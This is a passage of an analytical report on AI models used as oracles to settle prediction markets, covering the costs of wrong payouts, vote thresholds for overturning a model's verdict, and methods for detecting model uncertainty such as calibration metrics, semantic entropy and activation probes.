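The objection is arithmetically sound and can change whether a model should ask for a review. Suppose a wrong verdict sends $1,000,000 to the wrong side and causes $100,000 in costs that nobody gains from. With c at $5,000 and h at 1%, counting only those costs lowers the threshold from 98.5% to 94%, and a model that is right 90% of the time should still ask for a review. If those costs are only $20,000, the threshold is 74% and the same model should settle. But the objection applies only to bets. Oracles trigger insurance payouts too, and an insurer's gain doesn't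 help a policyholder who needed the money to replace a loss.

Even when a wrong verdict only transfers money among bettors, it gives people a reason to cause the error. Nechepurenko points out that payoffs can sum to zero across all traders while some of them gain a great deal. Once the true outcome is clear, an attacker can buy contracts on the losing side for a cent or two, manipulate the settlement and collect a dollar on each. Liu and colleagues used a market's open interest, the value of the positions still awaiting settlement, to estimate the possible gain. They compared this estimate with the stakes of UMA's voters in 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets. In 24 of them, the possible gain was larger than the value of the tokens needed to control the vote.

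An attacker can also target the evidence. Gensyn describes a market on the temperature in Paris that settled in April 2026 on the reading of a single airport sensor, which contradicted every other weather source in the city. One trader won more than $21,000. The authorities are investigating whether someone tampered with the sensor, perhaps with a hairdryer. A model told to rely on that sensor would have had no basis for flagging its verdict as uncertain.

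A wrong payout is also hard to undo. A self-executing contract pays automatically, and the recipients can withdraw the money at once. To correct the mistake, the platform then has to use its own funds to compensate the traders who should have been paid. If a market has 100,000 YES contracts and 100,000 NO contracts, backed by $100,000 in all, paying NO by mistake and then compensating YES costs the platform $100,000.

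Kalshi bore such a loss when it settled several markets on American football teams' win totals "in error", according to an email reproduced in *Why Wasn't Kalshi Paying Traders That Won NFL Futures Bets?*. It first reimbursed affected traders for the cost of their contracts, then credited them with the rest of the $1 each contract should have paid. Polymarket rarely gives refunds. According to Polymarket Guide's *Refunds*, the company may overturn an outcome and refund users at its discretion, usually by returning the cost of their bets or covering losses from before the rules were clarified.

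Traders who get no refund may go to court. One Polymarket contract asked whether Strategy, which holds a large reserve of Bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. Strategy sold some before the deadline but disclosed the sale afterwards, and the market settled as NO. Versions with later deadlines settled as YES. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* quotes a trader who argues that "a sale date and a disclosure date are not the same thing" and is taking legal action. A July 2026 news report that Liu and colleagues cite describes a lawsuit by traders over the ruling. A model might have used either date, and a firm verdict would have given nobody a reason to clarify the rule before the payout.

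The loss of trust is harder to estimate. In a16z crypto's article, Hall warns that bad settlements may drive away participants and their money until prices no longer predict anything stable. That hasn't happened so far. Trading on Polymarket and Kalshi has grown since the Ukraine minerals dispute, and daily volume in prediction markets has at times exceeded $1 billion. A run of errors by one model could damage trust more than a single disputed vote, because traders would expect the same error in every market the model settles, but there is no evidence on this yet.

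### What a certain event is worth

Errors also affect traders in markets that settle correctly, because the possibility of a wrong verdict changes prices beforehand. If an event has probability x and the adjudicator is wrong with probability e either way, the earlier formula for the price of a YES contract simplifies to

e + x(1 − 2e)

The contract is worth 1 − e if the event is certain to happen (x = 1) and e if it is impossible. With an error rate of 5%, all prices stay between 5 and 95 cents, and news that raises the probability of an event from 40% to 60% moves the price by 18 cents instead of 20.

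Someone who knows the adjudicator's error rate, e, can calculate the event's probability from the price as (price − e)/(1 − 2e). At a price of 90 cents, the probability is 90% if the adjudicator never errs, 94% if it errs 5% of the time and 100% if it errs 10% of the time. But the error rate varies from question to question, and few readers of a market price would know to ask for it. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) makes this argument about token votes. A price can correctly predict how the oracle will rule and still be a biased estimate of whether the event will happen, and casual observers can't separate the two.

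Warnings also reduce the error rate, e, by letting people review the doubtful verdicts. If every majority verdict from the three-model panel had triggered a payout, e would have been 17%, and a contract on an event that was sure to happen would have been worth about 83 cents, assuming errors in both directions were equally common. If people had reviewed the doubtful verdicts and erred 1% of the time, e would have fallen to about 1.5%, and the contract would have been worth about 98.5 cents.

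But errors may not be symmetrical. The panel's mistakes described earlier were all wrong NO verdicts. If an adjudicator wrongly rules NO on 10% of events that happened but never wrongly rules YES, a YES contract that pays $1 is worth 90 cents if the event is certain and nothing if it is impossible. YES prices are then too low for any event that has some chance of happening, and averaging over many markets doesn't remove this bias.

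Waiting for settlement also lowers prices. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, multiply a contract's expected payoff by a discount for the time money is locked up. Their example is a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months NO traded at about 96 cents, which offered a return of roughly 4.2% to anyone willing to wait most of the year. They estimated the discount from contracts whose outcome was almost certain. These contracts looked more underpriced the longer they had to run, and adjusting for the discount removed between 48% and 88% of that effect.

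Their discount covers every reason for a low price other than doubt about the event, including the risk that the oracle will rule wrongly. Some of the discount that looks like compensation for waiting may therefore be compensation for that risk.

### How many votes it takes to correct a model

Gensyn derives how large a majority of token holders should be needed to overturn a model's verdict. Let α be the share of votes needed to overturn the verdict and ε the chance that the verdict is wrong. One attacker controls some of the votes, and everyone else votes for the truth. There are two ways to force a wrong outcome:

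- If the verdict is right, which has probability 1 − ε, the attacker has to overturn it and needs a share α of the votes.
- If the verdict is wrong, which has probability ε, the attacker only has to stop the others from correcting it. They need a share α to do so, and they can't reach it if the attacker holds more than 1 − α.

Raising α makes a right verdict safer and a wrong one harder to correct. Gensyn scores each attack by multiplying its probability by the share of votes that the attacker can do without, and defines the system's vulnerability as the larger score:

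max{(1 − ε)(1 − α), εα}

As α rises, (1 − ε)(1 − α) falls and εα grows, so their maximum is smallest where they are equal, at α = 1 − ε. The vulnerability is then ε(1 − ε). For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, voters should need a 95% majority to overturn it, and the vulnerability is 4.75%. With a simple majority, it would be 47.5%.

This works only if the model is neutral, meaning that its verdict cannot depend on who has bet on what. If bettors can sway the verdict, ε is no longer fixed, and an attacker can try to make the first answer wrong and then defend it with just over 5% of the votes. The designer then has to plan for any ε between 0 and 1, so the worst-case vulnerability is the larger of α and 1 − α. It is lowest at α = 50%, where it equals 50%. Gensyn concludes that a simple majority is the best UMA can do, because the people who propose its outcomes can see the bets.

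In the Ukraine minerals market, a single holder had about a quarter of the voting power. That would have been far short of the 95% needed to overturn a neutral model's correct NO. But if the model had wrongly answered YES, the holder could have kept the error in place with just over 5% of the vote, about a fifth of what it had.

The best α depends heavily on the formula taking the larger of the two scores. If Gensyn had added them, the best α for any model that is right more than half the time would be 100%, and one dissenting vote could block any correction. The formula also assumes that all honest voters know the truth, but with a 95% requirement, honest voters who hold 6% of the votes can prevent a correction by misreading the rules.

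The pattern of errors matters too. In a market with several possible outcomes, an attacker who has bet on one particular wrong answer benefits only if the model gives that answer. Let ε* be the chance of the wrong answer that suits the attacker best. The required majority becomes

α = (1 − ε)/(1 − ε + ε*)

If a model is wrong 20% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over four wrong answers, ε* is 5%, the majority is 94% and the vulnerability is 4.7%. If all its errors fall on one answer, the majority is 80% and the vulnerability is 16%. Language models are closer to the second pattern because they tend to repeat the same mistakes. An attacker can look for those mistakes before placing a bet.

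Error rates also vary by subject, which an average doesn't show. The three-model panel did far better on sports than on companies, so one majority rule can't suit both. Gensyn would have the model report its chance of error on each question and set α to match. Overturning a verdict with a reported 5% chance of error would require a 95% majority, while one with a 30% chance would require 70%.

False confidence also makes a wrong verdict harder to correct. Suppose a model puts its chance of error at 2% when the true chance is 20%. The rule then requires a 98% majority to correct the verdict instead of 80%, so 2% of the votes can block a correction instead of 20%. The holder in the Ukraine case would have needed more than $2 million to buy about a quarter of the votes. At the same price, 20% would cost about $1.6 million and 2% about $160,000, and the attacker could sell the tokens afterwards.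 By Gensyn's measure, the platform would calculate its vulnerability as 2% when it is really 19.6%.

If the model makes the opposite mistake and reports 20% when the truth is 2%, the measure is again 19.6%, because an 80% majority of voters can then overturn a verdict that is almost certainly right. But collecting 80% of the votes is far harder than buying 2%, so false confidence is more dangerous in practice.

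Gensyn warns that its guarantee fails if the reported confidence is not calibrated, but it also expects models to estimate their own accuracy well. The models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment overestimated theirs.

### What doubt costs

A model that flagged every verdict would never make an unflagged error, but it would be useless. Reviewing even a tenth of the 159,447 proposals in Nechepurenko's census at $500 each would have cost about $8 million. In a small market, the review can cost more than the money at stake. If c is $500 and h is 1%, the threshold falls below 50% when L is less than about $1,020, so any model that does better than a coin toss should settle the market itself. The case for final verdicts by a model is therefore strongest in small, niche markets, which are the ones Delphi is meant for.

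Doubt about a verdict also ties up traders' money. Gebele and Matthes estimate that traders want an average return of 3% to 7% a year, depending on the method of estimation, for leaving money in a contract whose outcome is nearly certain. At those rates, locking up $1,000,000 for the six days that a disputed Polymarket market can take to settle costs between $500 and $1,100. The true cost may be higher, because traders require a higher annual return for very short waits.

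Traders who need their money before settlement can often sell. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* found trades within 24 hours of the first dispute in 2,347 of the 2,358 disputed markets it counted. Selling early costs little when the outcome is no longer in doubt. Gebele and Matthes found traders who buy winning contracts at 99.9 cents and hold them until settlement. The most profitable of them made $23,616 from 34,994 trades, typically gaining four cents on a trade and waiting about an hour. The discount is larger in a disputed market because buyers also take on the risk that the ruling goes against them.

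In Liu and colleagues' simulation, reviewers' pay stays modest even when checking costs more or less than the middle assumption. If checking costs each voter about $0.20, as it might with help from an AI agent, $20 per market is enough in 99% of the markets their scheme accepts. If it takes each voter 20 minutes, at a cost of $4, the amount needed rises to about $480. With the cost of locked funds added, c is at most about $1,600 for the $1,000,000 market, well below the $5,000 assumed earlier. This lower c raises the threshold from 98.5% to 98.8%. For the $10,000 market, c is about $490, close to the $500 assumed.

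Platforms can further reduce the cost of delaying a doubtful settlement by paying interest on the money held until then. Kalshi pays interest on users' balances, and Polymarket pays 4% a year on some long-running markets. Gebele and Matthes found that nearly certain contracts trade closer to $1 on Kalshi, as expected if waiting costs less there, though the two platforms differ in many other ways. When waiting costs less, a model needs to be more accurate before it should settle without a check.

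### Cardi B at the Super Bowl

A platform can also admit doubt in how it pays out. In February 2026 the rapper Cardi B danced among other celebrities in the Super Bowl halftime show. She had no microphone, and viewers couldn't tell whether she was singing along. Traders had put more than $47.3 million into Kalshi's market on who would perform and more than $10 million into Polymarket's (Cohen, 2026, *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B’s Super Bowl cameo*).

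Polymarket's market resolved as YES, and some users disputed it. Kalshi's rules excluded "just dancing in the background", a spokeswoman said in The Express Tribune's *Cardi B Super Bowl cameo triggers prediction market dispute*. Kalshi decided the case was ambiguous and used a clause that lets it settle such contracts at its discretion. It paid both sides the last price before it halted trading, 74 cents for each NO contract and 26 cents for each YES. The two payments add up to $1, so Kalshi kept none of the money.

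If 26% is taken as the chance that YES was the right answer, a NO ruling from Kalshi had a 26% chance of sending the full $1 to the wrong side. That averages 26 cents per contract. Under the split, 74 cents goes to the wrong side if the answer is YES and 26 cents if it is NO, which averages 38 cents. The split therefore misdirects more money on average, but it reduces the worst outcome from $1 to 74 cents. This makes sense if one large loss does more harm than several small ones, for example by driving a trader to court.

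A trader who held YES still complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American regulator of these markets, and asked for about $3,700. Steptoe, a law firm, advises platforms to disclose in advance how they will handle ambiguity and to limit their own discretion. But if a platform announced that it would pay out at the last price, traders could push that price in their favor shortly before the halt.

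Polymarket has a fixed version of the same idea. UMA's voters can answer "unknown", and each side then receives 50 cents. They gave that answer in 68 of the 3,323 votes that Liu and colleagues examined, about 2%. A model that may answer only YES or NO can't use either kind of payout, so on a question like this it would have had to give one side everything.

### A wrong settlement by an AI oracle

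Only one case of an AI adjudicator paying out on a wrong verdict appears to be on record, and few details are available. Opinion, a prediction market that uses an AI oracle, admitted that it had wrongly settled a market about MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet. In a Discord statement that Coinlive reposted, it attributed the error to "context contamination" in the index of sources that the oracle uses. A second Coinlive item, which cites the news service BlockBeats, dates the incident to 1 January and calls it an attack in which the oracle received incorrect information. Opinion's statement doesn't mention an attacker.

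Opinion did not disclose what the oracle had answered, how much money went to the wrong side, or whether the oracle had signaled any uncertainty, so the case can't be used to estimate L or to show that the error was unflagged. The company promised to fully compensate everyone affected, so it took on the loss. It also added a verification step in all its markets before any settlement reaches the blockchain, so it now has to check even verdicts that are obviously right.

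## How to detect that a model is unsure

To decide when to pay without a review, a platform needs to know p, the probability that a verdict is right. Nobody can observe p for a single verdict, so the platform has to estimate it from a signal, such as the confidence percentage a model reports or the variation between the model's answers. Each signal detects some kinds of error and misses others.

### How to score a confidence signal

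Researchers mostly use three measures. Here q is the confidence attached to a verdict, and a is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong.

- Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. Sort the verdicts into bands by confidence, usually ten bands of ten percentage points each. In each band, take the gap between average confidence and the share of right verdicts, ignoring its sign. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each band. Zero is perfect.
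- The Brier score is the average of (q − a)². Zero is perfect, and a model that reports 50% on everything scores 0.25.
- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a coin toss 0.5.

Suppose three models each rule on ten questions and each get seven right.

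| Model | Reported confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on five verdicts (four right), 60% on five (three right) | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
| B | 70% on all ten | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| C | 99% on the seven right, 95% on the three wrong | 0.278 | 0.271 | 1.00 |

Model A's 90% band is 80% accurate, a gap of 0.1, and its 60% band has no gap, so its ECE is 0.05. Its squared errors add up to 2.05, or 0.205 per verdict. Pairing each right verdict with each wrong one gives 21 pairs. The right verdict has the higher confidence in eight pairs and ties in ten. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (8 + 5)/21, or 0.62.

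Model B's confidence scores don help a platform choose which verdicts to check, even though they are perfectly calibrated. Model C is badly overconfident, but a platform that reviewed every verdict below 97% confidence would catch all its errors. The platform can also correct Model C's scores by recalibration, which means adjusting them to match past accuracy. Recalibration can't fix Model B's scores because they don't distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones.

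Recalibration also assumes that new questions resemble those used to fit the correction. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines this assumption in models that judge other models' answers. It fits a correction on one task and applies it to another. It treats a correction that doesn't work on the new task as a separate kind of failure, which can happen even when nobody is trying to fool the judge.

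### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model to give a numerical confidence with its verdict. This adds only a few words of output and works with any model, including hosted ones whose internal workings can't be inspected. In Kota's three-model panel, stated confidence separated unanimous verdicts into a group that was 98% accurate and a group that was 75% accurate.

Calibration varies a lot between models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models and compared their Brier scores. Two models beat the human tester, while several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its confidence accurately. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Larger models and more reasoning effort generally improved calibration, but newer models were not always better.

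*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that models are most overconfident on hard tests and often underconfident on easy ones. An average can hide this. If a model reports 90% confidence on every question and is right on 98% of the easy ones and 82% of an equal number of hard ones, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. A platform that trusted the 90% would review easy sports results unnecessarily and pay out on too many hard cases.

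*Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) reports some of the best recent figures for models that check facts. GPT-5.4 judged whether 95 claims were true. With web search, it got 93 right and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.0096. But low ECE is easy to achieve when nearly every answer is right. A model that reported 98% confidence on all 95 claims would have had an ECE of about 0.001 without being able to pick out the two errors. Yang also measured the average error rate as one accepts claims from most to least confident. It was 0.8%, compared with an average of 2.1% for a random order, so the confidence did carry some information, though two errors are too few to show how much.

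Yang built a second system that could answer "uncertain", and it did so on six of 95 claims. Five of the six relied on web pages, news or forums, but most of the other claims did too, so this doesn't show that weak sources caused the uncertainty. The system got two of the remaining 89 claims wrong. The search system answered all 95 and also got two wrong, so the option to abstain didn't reduce the number of errors on this small test.

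The main weakness of stated confidence is that models tend to overstate it. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) therefore instead combines the probabilities a model assigns to its output with the consistency of its answers, and uses the result to decide how to verify each claim.

### KalshiBench

The Kalshi questions that Kota used come from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, December 2025), a test of stated confidence. Nel gave five models 300 questions from markets that closed in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended. Each model answered yes or no and reported the probability of "yes". Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, and Nel concludes that extra reasoning makes calibration worse.

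Most of the 0.395 appears to come from GPT-5.2 misreading the scale. It reported 50% or more on 299 of the 300 questions but answered NO to 231 of them. It was evidently giving its confidence in its own answer, while the scoring treated the number as the probability of YES. A correct NO given at 95% therefore counted as a badly wrong forecast. Other models made the same mistake on some questions.

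Nel also reports each model's average confidence, counting a 20% chance of YES as 80% confidence in NO, which avoids most of this problem. The last column of the table is that average minus accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Published ECE | YES answers | Reports of 50% or more | Average overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.120 | 109 | 123 | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.284 | 96 | 257 | 9.4 points |
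| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.298 | 81 | 222 | 12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2, extended reasoning | 65.3% | 0.395 | 69 | 299 | 14.8 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.297 | 72 | 180 | 16.0 points |

All five models were still overconfident. When they reported more than 90% confidence, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time. But GPT-5.2 no longer stands out. The test also compares models from different companies, so it can't isolate the effect of reasoning. *ConfidenceBench* found that more reasoning usually helps.

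KalshiBench measures forecasting more than ruling. The prompt contained only the question and its description, and Nel describes no search tool. Kota states in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* that the models searched the web, but Nel's account doesn't support this. The models had to predict events they had no reports of, whereas an adjudicator reads evidence about something that has already happened. Kota's weaker models were about 82% accurate on questions from the same collection when they had search results to read. The overconfidence Nel measured may therefore not carry over to verdicts based on evidence.

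### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before writing each one, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the verdict is a single word, an operator can read the probability of "YES" directly. For longer answers, the operator can average the probabilities of the tokens. Using these probabilities adds nothing to the cost of a ruling, but it requires access to them, which OpenAI did not offer for GPT-4 at first.

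In long answers, a model's token probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording as well as about the facts. A model that is sure of France's capital may still split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris". A one-word verdict avoids this problem.

Token probabilities are a poor guide to whether a model is unsure when it reasons in writing before it answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested a seven-billion-parameter model trained to reason in this way. The model got 63% of the questions right, but its token probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.36, which suggests that they averaged about 99%. The model usually settles on an answer while it reasons, so it then gives the words of that answer a very high probability, even when the answer is wrong.

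Small differences between those near-certain probabilities were still informative. Their AUROC was 0.72, the highest of any method compared on those questions, so they resemble Model C's numbers. On six other sets of questions, their AUROC fell to 0.60.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

An operator can show a model its own answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and read the probability the model assigns to the word "True", which researchers call P(True). This method requires one short extra call to the model and access to its probabilities.

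*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) reports an average AUROC of 0.698 for P(True) across 30 combinations of models and tasks. P(True) improved with model size, so it may work better on current models than on those tested, which had at most 70 billion parameters.

Asking a model to check its answer relies on the same knowledge that produced the answer, so a model that has learned a false fact will often confirm it. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) used token probabilities, stated confidence and P(True) to pick out a model's least certain answers, then rewrote those answers to sound doubtful. This did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because the models were often certain when they were wrong.

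### Repeated samples and semantic entropy

A model that is guessing may give a different answer each time. An operator can run the same prompt several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and use the share of matching answers as a measure of confidence. UMA's bot costs half a cent per ruling, so ten runs would cost five cents.

Free-text answers are harder to compare because the same answer can take many forms. Farquhar and colleagues deal with this in four steps:

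1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Calculate each group's share of the answers, p₁, p₂ and so on.
4. Calculate the semantic entropy, H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ.

The version that uses only these shares doesn't need access to token probabilities, and *HalluScan* (2026) gives its formula. Farquhar and colleagues' standard version also weights the answers by those probabilities, and the two versions perform similarly.

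In one example, a model was asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. It sometimes gave the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. Those answers fall into different groups, which raises the entropy. The grouping can also go wrong. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated these as different answers and flagged a correct answer.

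Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 in tests, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording. If 5% of verdicts are wrong, and the uncertainty scores of right and wrong verdicts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.790 means that reviewing the most uncertain fifth of all verdicts would catch about 59% of the errors.

For a YES or NO verdict, there are only two groups, so semantic entropy depends entirely on the split of votes:

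| Split in ten runs | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 5 to 5 | 0.69 |
| 7 to 3 | 0.61 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.33 |
| 10 to 0 | 0 |

If ten runs return seven YES and three NO, the entropy of the answers is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or 0.61 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). Entropy rises as the split becomes more even, so it ranks verdicts in the same order as a count of the minority votes. It is zero when all ten answers agree, whether they are right or wrong. Ten runs can also agree by chance. A model that answers NO 90% of the time gives ten NOs in a row in about 35% of cases.

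Asking only for YES or NO also throws away information about how unsure the model is. Suppose a market depends on whether oil closed above $120, and three runs of the model return closing prices of $98, $107 and $112. All three runs give NO, so the entropy of the verdict is zero. But the entropy of the three prices is 1.10 nats, and the model clearly hasn't established the price. A platform could therefore ask for the underlying fact first and measure how much the answers vary between runs.

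Farquhar and colleagues did something similar with longer texts. They split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and they measured how closely its answers agreed with one another and with the original claim.

Rephrasing the question can reveal errors that repeating it word for word misses. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that disappear when someone rephrases the question from errors that recur whatever the wording. It calls the recurring errors "confabulation", but Farquhar and colleagues use that word for nearly the opposite, answers that change at random.

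Uncertainty is also harder to detect in long explanations. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first invented claim in a run with those that directly followed another invented claim. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on the claims that followed, although they were nearly four times as common. Once a false statement is in the text, the model continues from it with little sign of doubt. The models tested had at most eight billion parameters, but the result suggests that an adjudicator should repeat its whole analysis, because resampling only the final verdict would leave an early mistake in place.

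### Classifiers trained on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. To build one, researchers run the model on thousands of questions with known answers, record the activations for each answer, and train the probe to separate right from wrong. Using the probe takes little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. But it requires access to those activations, so an outside platform can build one only for an open model.

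Test results conflict on whether probes work better than sampling methods. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), the best probe beat the best sampling method by at least 0.367 AUROC in each of 12 combinations of models and question sets. Farquhar and colleagues had earlier found the reverse, with an AUROC of 0.687 for a probe and 0.790 for semantic entropy, a sampling method. The models and questions differ, so neither result shows which method is better in general.

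Some probes' high scores may come from shortcuts. If a model's wrong answers to one set of questions tend to be longer, a probe can score well by detecting length, but it will fail on questions where length is unrelated to correctness. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, prevented this by adding the word "True" or "False" to the end of each answer and training the probe to detect whether that word was accurate. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so the length or style of an answer alone couldn't predict whether the word was accurate.

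Their probes scored 0.69 to 0.76 on the kind of trivia they were trained on and 0.57 to 0.74 on two unfamiliar sets of questions. Ordinary probes did better on the familiar trivia for two of the three models but worse in five of six tests on unfamiliar questions. A platform that chose a probe by its score on familiar questions could therefore pick one that does worse on unfamiliar questions. All three models had only two or three billion parameters. The questions also tested memory, whereas an adjudicator mostly reads evidence.

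Probes can sometimes detect a likely error before the model has written anything. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested seven models for this early signal and found a statistically significant signal in two of them. They also tried to correct the errors by pushing the activations in the direction the probe had identified, but this failed in all seven models. A platform may therefore be able to use a probe to flag verdicts it should distrust, but not to correct them.

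### Errors that repeat

Models often give the same wrong verdict on every run, so it matters how well each method detects these errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's standard answer to each question and sampled 15 more. They counted a wrong answer as a repeated error if all the samples meant the same thing. They then measured how well each method separated right answers from repeated errors and, separately, from errors that varied. The ranges below cover four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of questions.

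| Method | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Among the methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting errors that vary across answers and the worst at detecting repeated ones. Its failure on repeated errors follows almost directly from its definition, since identical answers have zero entropy. The other methods don't have this limitation by definition, but all of them also did worse on repeated errors than on varying ones.

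Errors that a model repeats across samples may make up a growing share of the total. Tan and colleagues found that as models get larger, errors that vary between samples become much rarer, while the number of repeated errors stays about the same or rises slightly. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that on some sets of questions, the model was wrong in nearly half of the cases where all its samples agreed. That share depends on how hard the questions are and would be far lower on routine markets.

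The method in the last row of the table has a second model read the first model's answer, and adds a probe on the second model's activations. This works because the two models rarely both repeat the same wrong answer. In cases where Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer, Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake in only 9.6%. The benefit may be smaller on YES or NO markets, where models share more of their errors.

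### Checking claims against their sources

A platform can also test the evidence behind a verdict. A program splits the model's explanation into claims, opens the page that each one cites, and uses a model to check whether the page supports the claim. This takes one download and one model call per claim. It detects dead links like those in Polymarket's timelines, and the program can detect mislabeled pages by comparing the cited outlet with the web address.

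One answer can mix true and false statements, so *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) scores confidence in each claim separately. Its method bases the scores on agreement across samples and the model's check of its own work, then recalibrates them. A platform can use the scores to decide which sources to open first. The method reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on factual questions but did badly on questions with a false premise. A market rule can also contain a false premise, for example if it depends on when a deal takes effect but nobody has signed one.

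Agreement between models on a verdict can't replace checking their evidence. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), a study of models that verify biomedical claims and write out their evidence, warns that models may agree on a verdict even when their evidence is incomplete or doesn't come from the source.

Source checks fail when the evidence is real but insufficient. In Kota's question about Glen Powell, a program that compared each claim with its source page would have approved every claim, because he was missing from the lists of hosts. Such a program doesn't check whether the verdict follows from the claims.

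### Training for calibration

Developers can also train a model to report its confidence accurately. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani and colleagues subtract a penalty for inaccurate confidence:

reward = a − (q − a)²

If the model's best answer has a 70% chance of being right, reporting 70% gives an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49, while reporting 100% gives 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40. In general, if an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model reports p, and it then equals p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

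The logarithmic score, another common measure of confidence, has no upper limit on its penalty, so it can reward a model more for a deliberately wrong answer than for its best attempt. For example, an answer with a 50% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, where 0.69 is the average penalty, even if the model reports exactly 50% confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence receives zero.

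Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that each came with several paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other sets.

| Model | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE | Accuracy, other sets | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
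| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with confidence penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated calibration error on similar questions but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The improvement came mainly from the reward. When the model trained with the ordinary reward was told to analyze its uncertainty before reporting a number, its expected calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

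This training is relevant to settling markets because it taught the model to report less confidence when the decisive paragraph was missing. Kota's models did not do this when they treated missing evidence as proof that something had not happened. But the trained model's ECE on other questions was still high, at 0.21, and it sometimes reported high confidence in several contradictory answers.

*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by having the model report confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer, and using both in training. The aim is to improve calibration without losing much accuracy.

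A platform would need a large set of correct verdicts to train its own adjudicator this way. If it used UMA's past rulings, the model would learn to predict how often UMA agrees with it. In a case like the Ukraine minerals market, the model could correctly expect UMA to agree and so be highly confident in a false YES.

### Which errors each signal can reveal

The signals respond to different causes of error, and a platform can combine them. The table applies the test results to the kinds of mistakes adjudicators make. Its entries are partly inference, because nobody appears to have compared all these methods on actual market rulings.

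| Cause of the error | Signals most likely to reveal it | Signals likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The model guesses, and its guess changes | Repeated samples, semantic entropy, probes | Token probabilities read after written reasoning |
| The model has learned a false fact or always misreads the rule | Probes, especially with a second model; rephrasing, in some cases | Repeated samples, semantic entropy |
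| The search missed the decisive page | Stated confidence, if training included incomplete evidence | Repeated samples, source checks |
| The model invents a source | Source checks | Any check that only looks for a link |
| The source itself is false | Comparison with an independent source | Every signal taken from the model alone |

The only way to allow for false sources, such as a tampered sensor, is to lower the model's confidence in advance, based on how often sources of that type are false. If one market in 100 depends on a false source and the model follows it, accuracy can't exceed 99%, however well the model reads. In the earlier example of a market where a wrong payout costs $1,000,000, the platform should settle without a review only when the model's confidence is above 98.5%. False sources alone would account for two-thirds of the 1.5% error that this threshold permits.

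## When a model should abstain, and how it should state its doubt

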